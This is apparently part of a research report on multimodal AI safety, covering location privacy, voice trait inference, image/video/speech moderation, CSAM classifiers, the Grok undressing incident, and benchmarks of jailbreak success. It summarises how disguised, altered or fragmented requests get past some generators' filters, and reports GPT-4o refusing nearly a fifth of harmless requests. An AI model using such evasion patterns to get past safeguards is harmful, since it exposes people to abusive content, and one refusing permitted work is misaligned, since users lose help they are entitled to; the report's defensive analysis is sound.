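*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) matches the detail of a model's answer about location to what the picture shows. Depending on the picture, the model should withhold the location or name only the continent, name the country or city, or give the exact place. A private home calls for less detail than a public landmark. Refusing every question about location would frustrate a traveller who wants to know which cathedral is in an old holiday photo.

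The four open models in the study often gave the wrong amount of detail. The researchers found that a model's internal state before it answered was a better guide to the right level of detail than the answer itself. They used this to steer the model towards more or less detail as it wrote. The table compares this method with others on one model, Qwen3.5-4B.

| Method | Too much detail | Too little detail |
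|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Written privacy policy in the prompt | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Steering | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Retraining on suitable answers | 13.2% | 22.6% |

Retraining protected privacy best but more than doubled the share of answers that were too vague. Steering kept more of the useful answers, though it still revealed too much in almost a third of cases. With all these methods, the answer depends on the picture and not on who is asking. So a stalker with a photo of his victim outside a famous café would still get the address, while a woman trying to find her late grandmother's house might not.

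People can also protect a photograph before posting it. Shi and colleagues built a tool that changes small clues in a photograph to point to a different place, which cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate at locating photographs to within a kilometre from 25.7% to 3.8%. The tool can't help with photographs that are already online or that someone else posts.

### Does "ungrounded" survive better models?

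OpenAI's reassurance depended on GPT-4V's accuracy being limited to the city level, and it failed once models improved. The definition of ungrounded inference has a similar weakness because it depends on what audio can reveal. If a future model could estimate a speaker's income correctly 90% of the time, OpenAI's definition, read literally, would move income from the category that calls for refusal to the one that calls for a hedged answer. A fraudster choosing whom to call would then get a fairly reliable answer, so the rule would weaken as the inference became more useful to him.

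The sound of a voice contains no record of a person's beliefs or criminal convictions, but a model can still beat chance by recognising the speaker's group and applying that group's statistics. For example, if 70% of people with a certain accent share a religion, a model that recognises the accent perfectly and always guesses that religion will be right about 70% of them. It still has no evidence about what any particular speaker believes. A developer could therefore define an ungrounded inference as one that relies on a person's group instead of on evidence about that person, and this definition would still apply as models improve.

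For health, the developer needs a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on whether the inference is accurate. Wang, Lin and colleagues cite earlier programs built to detect Parkinson's disease from the voice, and such an inference can rest on evidence about the speaker. An employer who runs a job applicant's interview through a model that does this can harm the applicant precisely because the inference is correct.

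*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models (2026)* treats privacy as a question of whether a model infers, keeps or reveals more than the task requires. It also covers people in the background, whom GPT-4o's definitions of trait inference don't mention separately. However, its category for sensitive traits includes only those that nobody explicitly requested, so the employer's explicit request would fall outside it.

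A developer could instead ask two separate questions: whether the recording supports the answer, and whether the answer could harm the person.

| | Answer could seriously harm the person | Little risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Recording supports the answer** | An employer asks whether an applicant's voice suggests Parkinson's disease: refuse | A drama student asks what accent an actor is using: answer with a hedge |
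| **Recording doesn't support the answer** | A landlord asks whether a caller has a criminal record: refuse | A listener asks what colour a radio presenter's eyes are: explain that audio can't show this |

Better models could move a case from the bottom row to the top, but they would still refuse a harmful request. GPT-4V's rule against inferring age or race applied even though those traits are often visible. EU law similarly bans some biometric and emotional inferences even when they are accurate.

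Analyzing a voice recording for signs of illness may be acceptable or harmful, depending on whose voice it is. A patient might want to know whether her own voice shows signs of Parkinson's, but a general chatbot can't confirm that the voice is hers. It could refuse to assess the recording and suggest that she see a doctor, while a clinic that has checked her identity could offer the test in its own app.

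## Sexual, violent and other prohibited content

Developers had few existing rules for requests to name a speaker or judge a stranger's traits, but many for sexual, violent and criminal material, because text models had been refusing to write it for years. The natural first step is to apply the categories used for text to each new modality. This works well when the harm comes from the words, but less well when it comes from a tone of voice or from altering someone's photograph without their consent.

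### Speech

When OpenAI read its text safety tests to GPT-4o in a synthetic voice, the model refused almost as reliably as it did in writing:

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were not unsafe | 95% | 93% |
| Harmless requests that the model did not refuse | 81% | 82% |

Unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts alongside these scores. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size with 300 prompts, but with 3,000 it would be a small but real weakening in safety. GPT-4o was also overcautious in both forms, refusing nearly one in five of the harmless test requests.

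Both columns grade only transcripts, and OpenAI's live moderation read only transcripts too. With sexual or threatening speech, the harm can lie entirely in what a transcript leaves out:

| Transcript | Harmless recording | Harmful recording |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, keep going" | A physiotherapist encourages a patient. | The assistant moans between the words. |
| "I know what time you get home" | A courier arranges a delivery. | The assistant whispers it slowly, for a message that a man will send to his ex-wife. |
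| A love scene that never mentions age | An adult voice reads it. | A childlike voice reads it. |

The last row describes the most serious case, because the voice alone turns adult material into the sexualisation of a child. Fixed adult voices remove much of this risk, but a model that can play characters might raise its pitch when a user asks it to play someone younger. The developer then needs either a check on the audio itself or a rule that applies regardless of how the voice sounds, such as GPT-4o's ban on erotic speech.

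Companies that build their own voice products face the same gap. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the free moderation model that OpenAI offers them. The model accepts text and images, flags each category separately and can report which type of input triggered the flag. It doesn't accept audio, so a company has to transcribe speech first, and the transcript won't capture moans or whispering.

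### Images

An image can supply the part of a request that makes it prohibited, as when someone photographs a neighbour's front door and types "how do I get past this lock?" OpenAI tests whether its models respond safely to such combinations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because the models answer these tests in text, the existing rules for text need little adjustment.

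Generating images requires more checks. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 with two underlying models, Sunburst and Flare. It keeps the three stages of checks from Images 2.0. These checks would apply if, for example, a man uploaded a holiday photo of a colleague wrapped in a towel and typed "remove the towel".

1. **The request.** From the words alone, the towel could be lying on a chair. A language model now makes this check, in place of the classifiers that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes.
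2. **The inputs.** The combined analysis of text and photo is the first point at which the product could work out what the man wants.
3. **The finished image.** This check could still catch the nudity if the earlier ones had missed his intention.
4. **Later monitoring.** OpenAI also reviews activity after the event, and it runs several stages of evaluation for the riskiest categories involving minors.

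OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. It published only percentages, so the prompt and failure counts below are the smallest whole numbers that match those percentages. The columns for acceptable and blocked images refer to Sunburst.

| Category | Prompts | Acceptable image | Blocked | Prohibited image shown: Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
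| Sexual | 193 | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% (1) | 1.04% (2) | 2.07% (4) |
| Hate | 555 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% (2) | 0.36% (2) | 0.36% (2) |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% (3) | 1.93% (9) | 1.93% (9) |
| Extremism | 39 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 2.56% (1) |
| Self-harm | 265 | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% (3) | 1.13% (3) | 1.51% (4) |
| Political | 282 | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% (1) | 0.71% (2) | 1.06% (3) |
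| Abuse | 118 | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% (2) | 2.54% (3) | 2.54% (3) |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 245 | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% (7) | 3.27% (8) | 2.45% (6) |
| Other | 913 | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% (15) | 1.53% (14) | 2.08% (19) |

Sunburst's failure rate for sexual images was a quarter of Images 2.0's, but this is weak evidence that Sunburst is safer because it rests on one failure against four. Even if Images 2.0 also failed the prompt that Sunburst failed, the two would differ on only three prompts. Two equally safe generators would split three such prompts 3–0 in one direction or the other a quarter of the time. The perfect score for extremism is even weaker evidence, since with no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 7%.

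None of the differences in prohibited images shown was statistically significant, including the fall from nine to three in violence and gore. Some other changes were significant, such as the rise in the share of hate prompts that led to an acceptable image, from 82.7% with Images 2.0 to 87.7% with Sunburst. However, OpenAI made 54 comparisons by category without adjusting for their number, so two or three could look significant by chance alone.

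Sunburst's safeguards worked much better on sexual content than on wrongdoing. They stopped 172 of the 173 sexual prompts that didn't end in an acceptable image, compared with 25 of 32 (78%) for wrongdoing. This is probably because a program can recognise nudity by its appearance, whereas a forged parking permit looks just like a real one. A developer with these results should probably work on wrongdoing first, even though sexual images attract more attention.

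OpenAI warns that the new generator's realism could make sexual and political deepfakes more convincing. But it counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "other", together with religious satire and jailbreak attempts, so readers can't tell how many of the 15 failures in that category involved a real person.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) independently tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, on the T2ISafety benchmark. Nano Banana Pro was safe 52% of the time and Seedream 4.5 was safe 40% of the time. Both did poorly on violent and disturbing images. OpenAI used different prompts in its own tests, so these scores don't show that either generator is less safe than ChatGPT's.

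The two products also failed differently. Nano Banana Pro tends to alter a prompt quietly and generate a milder image, while Seedream either blocks a request or lets it through. *A Safety Report* describes what Seedream lets through as often highly toxic. ChatGPT seems to use both approaches. It answers most political prompts with an acceptable image and blocks most sexual ones, so a sexual prompt that gets past the checks is more likely to produce exactly what the user asked for.

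OpenAI has since replaced this generator. *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 4, 2026) announces short looping animations (GIFs) and reports that people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. At that volume, one prohibited image in a million would mean 4,000 a week. Animation also creates a new problem for the checks, because two clothed figures can look innocent in every frame while their movements simulate sex.

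### Video

Sora 2 had this problem on a larger scale until OpenAI shut it down. Its safeguards examined frames, written scene descriptions, and audio transcripts. To test them, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts through red teaming and gave them to a version of the model that complied with every request. It then measured how many of the unsafe videos the safeguards blocked and how many harmless ones they let through.

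| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| The same, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

These figures look worse than those for Images 2.5 because they measure something different. Sora 2's safeguards missed 4.9% of existing violent videos, while Sunburst showed a prohibited image for 0.64% of all violent prompts, most of which had led to an acceptable picture. When a violent prompt did not lead to an acceptable picture, Sunburst's safeguards stopped it about 96% of the time, close to Sora 2's 95.1%.

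The trade-off is clearest in the self-harm row. The safeguards let through only 3 in 1,000 unsafe videos but blocked 54 in 1,000 harmless ones, which might include a charity's film about recovery. For violence, they blocked fewer harmless videos but let through far more unsafe ones. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a stricter threshold for self-harm would make sense because the viewer may be the person at risk.

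Red teamers also tested wrongdoing, the weakest category for images, but the table has no score for it because OpenAI published none. The safeguards checked the soundtrack through a transcript, so a video of a dark room with only screams in the audio might have passed.

OpenAI also set different standards for creating a video and for sharing it. A video that an adult was allowed to make might not qualify for Sora's public feed, which aimed to show only material suitable for teenagers. If an uploaded picture seemed to show a child, tighter limits applied to everything the user made from it.

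### Child sexual abuse material

Neither table has a row for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a developer can't test for it in the same way as other content. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing such images is a crime in most of the world and that each viewing harms the victim again. A red teamer who got a generator to produce such an image would have created illegal material. Outside researchers also can't collect a test set or repeat a company's measurements.

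Developers therefore rely on indirect methods. They filter the training data and can lawfully test related behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to generate adult nudity and whether it recognises that a person in an ordinary photo is a child. Good results on both tests make it less likely that the model will produce sexual images of children, but they don't measure that risk.

They also check what users upload. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known abuse images. This method can't recognise new images, and AI-generated ones are usually new, so OpenAI also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market and argues that their makers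 have little incentive to publish evidence of how well they work.

OpenAI announced its own classifier on November 16, 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It also published a model card (OpenAI, 2026), which Rodriguez and colleagues call the first of its kind. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, let OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. This arrangement gets around the legal problem for detection, but it doesn't show how often a generator would produce such images.

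The classifier is free for approved organisations. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a group that makes open safety tools.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate. For example, if the old tool flags 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, and the new one flags 520, including the same 100, precision rises from 10% to 19%.

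The improvement spares reviewers from looking at hundreds of innocent family photos, but it doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss. Results from early partners don't measure this either. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two companies have different users and counted different outcomes, so the lower figure at invideo AI doesn't necessarily mean the classifier performed worse there.

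The most worrying result Rodriguez and colleagues report is that the main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. An overall recall figure could have hidden this gap. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing it and expect the company to investigate the cause. They also note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, since their makers publish no such figures.

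Directly testing whether a generator can produce child sexual abuse material requires a defence in national law, as it does under the EU's rules. In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised developers and child-safety organisations run such tests. Authorisation has to be narrow, because anyone caught with illegal images could otherwise claim to have been testing, but without it a developer may learn about a failure only when an offender finds it.

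When users look for abusive material in ChatGPT, OpenAI now also interrupts them with a warning and directs them to help, then removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. A false alarm does more harm than an ordinary refusal. A survivor describing her own childhood could lose access to her account for a day, so it matters that OpenAI keeps specialist support available during the pause.

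### The Grok case

OpenAI's guidance for companies that build on its models, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends thinking about misuse as early as possible, especially in products with messaging, uploads or image editing. At the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok had all three and was part of X, a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

In late December 2025, X let people use Grok to edit pictures on the network. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests to put the women in bikinis or transparent underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly beneath the originals. Some of the photographs showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate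 includes images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as nudes.

xAI had been warned. Its own usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, and in August 2025 a reporter for The Verge had obtained topless video of Taylor Swift from Grok's "spicy" setting without asking for nudity. The category existed, then, but the product didn't enforce it.

Judging by what got through, Grok lacked an effective check on the photograph and the instruction together, like the one OpenAI describes for "remove the towel". It also had no way for the person in the photograph to agree or object before the edit appeared. A better nudity filter would have solved only part of the problem, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is ordinary. The edit was abusive because a stranger had undressed her in the image without her consent and shown the result to her followers.

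Regulators acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on January 14, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on January 26.

xAI's first response was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to trace but left the ability in place, and the British prime minister's office objected that it turned unlawful images into a premium service. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. It would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. His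 statement covered only nudity, so it didn't answer the complaint about children in underwear or swimwear.

The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes has a similar limit, so it might not cover many of the bikini pictures, although other laws could still apply. A developer that wants to prevent a second Grok case has to refuse more than the ban prohibits, such as any edit that makes a real person's clothing more revealing.

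### Adult content for adults

A developer could avoid many of these problems by banning all sexual content, but some companies want to offer it to adults. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, on the principle of treating adult users like adults. OpenAI later postponed the change. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film.

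The argument for allowing erotica is that it is legal and common in written form, and that a ban also restricts romance novelists, sex educators and couples. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded in The New York Times to Altman's announcement. He didn't oppose erotica itself, but he doubted that OpenAI had dealt with the mental health risks of intense attachment to a chatbot, and he wanted the company to publish evidence instead of asking for trust.

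Age checks are another weak point. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 50,000 are under 18, and its age-prediction system recognises 95% of the minors but wrongly flags 10% of the adults. The service would give 2,500 minors access to adult material and ask 95,000 adults to prove their age. OpenAI already applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18, and trained GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with them. The model scored better than its predecessor in all six of the company's tests for this age group, which include sexual content and gore. But those tests measure how the model treats users identified as minors, so they don't cover minors whom the age-prediction system misses.

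Allowing sexual content also makes a generator's other safeguards harder to build. Under a complete ban, a classifier can block any image that contains a naked body. Once a company allows nude images of invented adults, the classifier has to distinguish a 19-year-old from a 17-year-old and an invented face from a real person's, and a mistake in either case can produce an illegal image. Written erotica about invented adults doesn't require a classifier to judge faces, so a company could allow it in text and still refuse it in pictures and video. Before allowing it in speech, the company would need a reliable way to detect a childlike voice.

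## Risks the categories miss and how the list is revised

A developer can write and test a rule for every category and still miss a harm that arises only when parts of a request are combined. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a teacher at her desk and a news photograph of a table covered in seized drugs, then types "put her behind the table". Each input is harmless on its own and would pass a check, but the finished image suggests that the teacher deals drugs.

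Better filters for each input wouldn't help, because each one classified its input correctly. The developer has to check the inputs together or check the output. A check on the output also has to consider what the picture implies about a real woman, because the picture shows no nudity or blood.

### More inputs, more combinations

A product that accepts text, images, audio and video has 15 possible combinations of input types: four single types, six pairs, four sets of three and one set of all four. A team that tests each modality separately covers four of these. Users can also spread a request over several turns and change a picture slightly each time.

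Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, a benchmark for generators of video with sound, distinguish three ways in which a request can contain harm:

- **Composed harm.** Every input is harmless alone, as with the teacher.
- **Diluted harm.** At least one input is harmful and at least one is harmless. For example, a recorded threat might arrive with a holiday photo and a cheerful script.
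- **Full harm.** Every input is harmful.

A filter that examines one modality at a time can catch diluted and full harm if it covers the right modality. It can catch composed harm only by wrongly flagging content that is harmless on its own.

### Joined and edited images

UniSAFE, the benchmark with separate category lists for images and text, tests whether the form of a request changes the result. Lee and colleagues wrote 781 descriptions of harmful images and turned each into four kinds of request. They also wrote 1,226 descriptions of harmful text and turned each into three, for a total of 6,802 test cases. Requests made from the same description have the same intended harm but different inputs. The table gives the percentage of responses that the graders judged harmful for three of the systems tested.

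| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 (open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from typed text | 26.4 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| Edit of one image | 29.0 | 51.6 | 44.9 |
| Two images joined | 34.8 | 43.5 | 26.1 |
| Image edited over several turns | 31.3 | 53.9 | 17.4 |
| Text from typed text | 6.2 | 36.4 | 44.3 |
| Text from an image | 5.5 | 26.5 | 32.8 |
| Text from an image and text interpreted together | 12.7 | 36.0 | 34.6 |

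GPT-5 produced harmful pictures about a third more often when it joined two images than when it worked from typed text. Gemini produced them no more often when joining images than when working from text, but did so more often when editing images. Newer models have since replaced both, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

OmniGen2 shows the opposite pattern, probably because it is bad at complicated edits. A model that can't join two pictures when instructed won't produce the harmful result, and a test may count this as safety. If OmniGen2's developer improved its editing but left the safeguards alone, its safety failure rate could rise.

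Something similar may have happened to Show-o, another open model. Its rate of harmful answers to typed requests rose from 15.5% to 54.1% in the second version. But that version also used a different underlying language model, so its better abilities may not be the cause. Lee and colleagues report that more capable models are less safe in general. Among the four models whose scores they list for this comparison, that holds for text, but the better image generators weren't consistently less safe.

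Lee and colleagues tested the commercial services with the services' own safeguards on, and recorded whether the service had blocked a request or the model had declined it. Every image refusal came from the service, while most of GPT-5's text refusals came from the model. A company that builds on an image generator therefore needs to know which filters come with the generator.

Three AI models graded the responses, two of them from the same families as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. On a sample, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with those of three human annotators.

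Older tests seldom include combined images. *A Safety Report* gave Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 low scores using T2ISafety, which supplies only text prompts, so those scores don't show how either generator handles two photographs together.

### Video with sound

Multi2AV-Safety covers all 11 combinations with 11,024 harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues tested three open generators and Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's commercial service. They left Seedance's safeguards on and counted any request it blocked as a failed attack.

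Seedance produced the intended harmful video for 34% of requests, compared with 73% to 92% for the open generators. But its rate ranged from 5.5% for requests that combined an image, audio and video to 65.9% for those that combined text, audio and video. Overall, 45% of requests with text succeeded, compared with 17% of those without it. Written instructions may help the generator combine the other inputs, but the groups also contained different mixtures of attacks, so the comparison isn't exact. A developer that published only the 34% figure would hide the much higher rate for requests combining text, audio and video.

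Only 1,450 of the requests (13%) involve composed harm. In the rest, at least one input is harmful by itself. The overall rates are therefore evidence of how generators handle mixed inputs in general, and weaker evidence about cases like the teacher's.

Jiang and colleagues also varied how openly each request expressed its aim. These are the percentages that succeeded:

| Kind of request | LTX-2 | MiniMax-H3 | daVinci-MagiHuman | Seedance 2.0 |
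|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 96.2 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 31.2 |
| Disguised as something else | 83.5 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 34.8 |
| Altered text or speech | 88.0 | 52.6 | 78.7 | 44.7 |
| Split into a sequence of harmless fragments | 88.0 | 59.5 | 70.8 | 42.1 |

Hiding the aim of a request made attacks less successful on all three open generators but more successful on Seedance. A disguised request is harder for the generator to understand, which weakens the attack if there is little protection to get past. On Seedance, the disguise presumably helped more by evading the safeguards than it hurt by confusing the generator. A developer that tests its filters only with plain requests will therefore overestimate how well they work.

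Three AI graders agreed unanimously on only 62% of the benchmark's videos, and they missed some harm that came from sound and picture together. Jiang and colleagues therefore had all 32,592 videos judged by three safety experts, who agreed unanimously on 96%.

### Safety filters for mixed inputs

One solution is a filter that examines every modality at once. Jiang and colleagues tried two such filters, Qwen3-Omni and GuardReasoner-Omni, which caught 61% and 72% of the harmful requests. Both did worse with three or four inputs than with two. Six filters that could examine only some of the modalities caught between 10% and 60%.

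The team then trained its own filter, PerceptGuard, to judge each input separately and the request as a whole. It caught 86% of the requests in the benchmark, but all of them are harmful, so the test doesn't measure how many harmless requests PerceptGuard would block.

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error. The researchers combined 37 existing datasets into 183,977 samples, about a fifth of them harmless and more than half of them jailbreaks. They tested 15 models as filters on these samples, including dedicated safety filters and general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The filters judged requests on their own, so the results don't describe any finished product with its safeguards on.

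Two of the tests check whether a filter flags requests for the right reason:

- **Blank inputs.** The team replaced pictures with blank ones, recordings with silence and words with filler. A filter that still reports danger isn't basing its verdict on the content.
- **Suspicious phrasing.** Many known jailbreaks ask the model to read an activity from a picture and list the steps. The team paired this kind of wording with harmless pictures, recordings and videos, which a filter should let through.

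Dedicated filters often failed both tests, and they struggled when an attacker hid the aim across several inputs. A filter that relies on wording will block a pupil who asks for the steps in a photographed science experiment, and it may miss an attacker who rephrases the request. Large general-purpose models did well as filters even without special training. This favours designs like the one in ChatGPT Images 2.5, where a reasoning model examines the prompt and the uploaded picture together. However, a large model costs more to run on every request.

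### Noise, echoes and interruptions

A related problem with speech is that a model can answer the same words differently when the recording is bad. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o's safe behaviour seemed to weaken with noise, echoes and interruptions, but it gave no failure rate.

Noise could weaken the protection at two points. If the model learned to refuse mainly from clean speech, it may not recognise a forbidden request over the sound of traffic. The moderation classifier's transcript may also lose an important word. "How do I get into her flat?" might be transcribed as "How do I get into a flat?", which a tenant who has lost his keys could ask. Interruptions are a separate problem, because a user may cut the model off halfway through a refusal and leave it to continue from an unfinished sentence.

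A team can measure how audio conditions affect a model's answers by playing it the same prompts under different conditions. For example, it could record 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, then play each one clean, with kitchen noise, with an echo and with an interruption. If unsafe answers rose from 3% in the clean version to 7% in the noisy one, the team could attribute the increase to the noise, because nothing else had changed. The harmless requests would show whether the model also refuses more often when the audio is poor.

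Testing whether a model stays safe when interrupted is more important for GPT-Live because it listens while it speaks, so interruptions are a normal part of using it. OpenAI had red teamers test changes to the audio but published no score for noise, echoes or interruptions. Its published results show how often GPT-Live gave safe answers about self-harm in OpenAI's tests, but not whether it does as well on a busy street.

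### Emotional reliance, from a remark to a score

Some risks are observed before they are added to the taxonomy. In August 2024, OpenAI left emotional reliance off its scorecard for GPT-4o's voice and discussed it as an effect on society. In a system card passage quoted in Laptop Mag's *You might accidentally fall in love with ChatGPT's advanced Voice Mode*, the company warned that audio might increase the risk by making conversation more human-like. It also suggested that long use could affect people's manners. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users 'emotionally attached'* explains that OpenAI's models let users interrupt at any time, which would be rude between people.

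In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped, and that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's intended behavior by 65% to 80%. OpenAI then added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. It defines the category as output related to unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it, and keeps it separate from signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

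GPT-Live brought the category back to voice in July 2026, almost two years after the first remark. A higher score means safer responses:

| Test set | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The synthetic prompts suggest a large improvement, but the real recordings show none. This may be because OpenAI wrote the synthetic prompts from its policies, so they probably state the problem plainly. The problem is easy to recognise in "Promise you'll never leave me", but harder to notice when a man mentions, during 40 minutes of pleasant conversation, that he no longer answers his friends' messages.

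GPT-Live-1's lower score on real recordings is more worrying than it looks, because OpenAI built that set around cases where the older models had given less than ideal responses. That should have favoured the new model.

Neither score measures whether users become dependent. A grader can judge whether "you can always talk to me instead" is a bad reply to someone who is avoiding her sister, but researchers would have to follow users like her for months to find out whether they see their families less. The GPT-Live card has no score for OpenAI's other worry, about manners.

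### When a lower score should delay a release

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 despite the drop in score from 0.88 to 0.82, which it describes as slight and not statistically significant. If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, the share of unacceptable answers rose from 12% to 18%, a 50% increase.

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the test was small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of recordings. If it used 200 per model, the change in the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 13, a range that includes both no change and a doubling of bad answers. The observed gap would normally be significant with more than about 270 recordings per model, so OpenAI probably used fewer.

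A developer can avoid the ambiguity by choosing the largest acceptable decline before it sees the scores, then releasing the model only if the test rules out a larger one. Suppose the limit is 3 percentage points. If two models are equally safe and both score 0.88, the developer needs about 1,450 recordings of each to have an 80% chance of passing at the usual 95% confidence level. Because this is expensive, a team could reserve it for a few severe categories and accept rougher tests elsewhere.

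The argument for releasing GPT-Live is that a delay would have kept users on Advanced Voice Mode, which gave many more unsafe answers about illicit behaviour. But a developer can't simply add up improvements and declines, because they may affect different people. A teenager who has come to depend on the assistant doesn't benefit when it gets better at refusing to help someone plan a burglary. A more natural voice may also lead to longer conversations, which would increase the number of bad answers even if the failure rate stayed the same.

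No formal threshold settled the matter. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the launch, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover emotional reliance. For categories outside such a framework, a developer could use rules like these:

| Finding before release | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The product regularly produces something the law bans | Delay the release, or withhold the ability responsible |
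| A severe category has clearly become worse | Delay until a fix passes a new test |
| A severe category may have become worse, but the test is too small to tell | Test that category further before a wide release |
| A mild category has become slightly worse, and users can undo the harm | Release, and set a level of complaints that will trigger a fix |

On these rules, emotional reliance would belong in the third row, since the harm can be serious and the score left the question open.

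The choice of baseline matters too. On mental health, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October 2025 version of its predecessor but better than the August one, so either comparison alone would have been misleading. Small declines can also add up. If four releases score 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82, each decline may be too small to be significant, but the last model gives 50% more bad answers than the first. A developer should therefore compare each release with both the previous version and the best earlier one.

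GPT-Live-1 is no longer the current model, and OpenAI lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. The 0.82 and 0.91 results are for the July model and may not hold for its successor. Even a small update can change how a model responds to a lonely user, so each update needs to be tested separately.

### Judging outcomes instead of category matches

Before OpenAI moved its image tests from matching categories to judging real harm, it changed how it trained its text models in a similar way. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) describes a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The user might be planning a display or building a bomb, so OpenAI now trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of only deciding whether to refuse.

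Judging outcomes keeps trivial cases, such as the cartoon sword fight, out of the failure rate. It also lets the developer count the picture of the teacher as a failure, since it could get her fired even though it might not match any heading.

The disadvantage is that results become harder to compare. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 images with an old generator and 1,000 with a new one, then grades both sets by both methods:

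| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Images that match a prohibited category | 50 (5.0%) | 45 (4.5%) |
| Images likely to cause real harm | 15 (1.5%) | 20 (2.0%) |

If the developer had published the old generator's result under the first method and the new generator's under the second, the failure rate would have appeared to fall from 5% to 2%, even though harmful images became more common. Grading both generators by both methods when the standard changes solves this problem.

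OpenAI did part of this by testing Images 2.0 again alongside its successors. The model's failure rate in the retest, 1.64%, can be compared with 1.41% for Flare and 1.09% for Sunburst, but not with the April figure. OpenAI still reports results by category, so the taxonomy remains useful for showing where failures occur.

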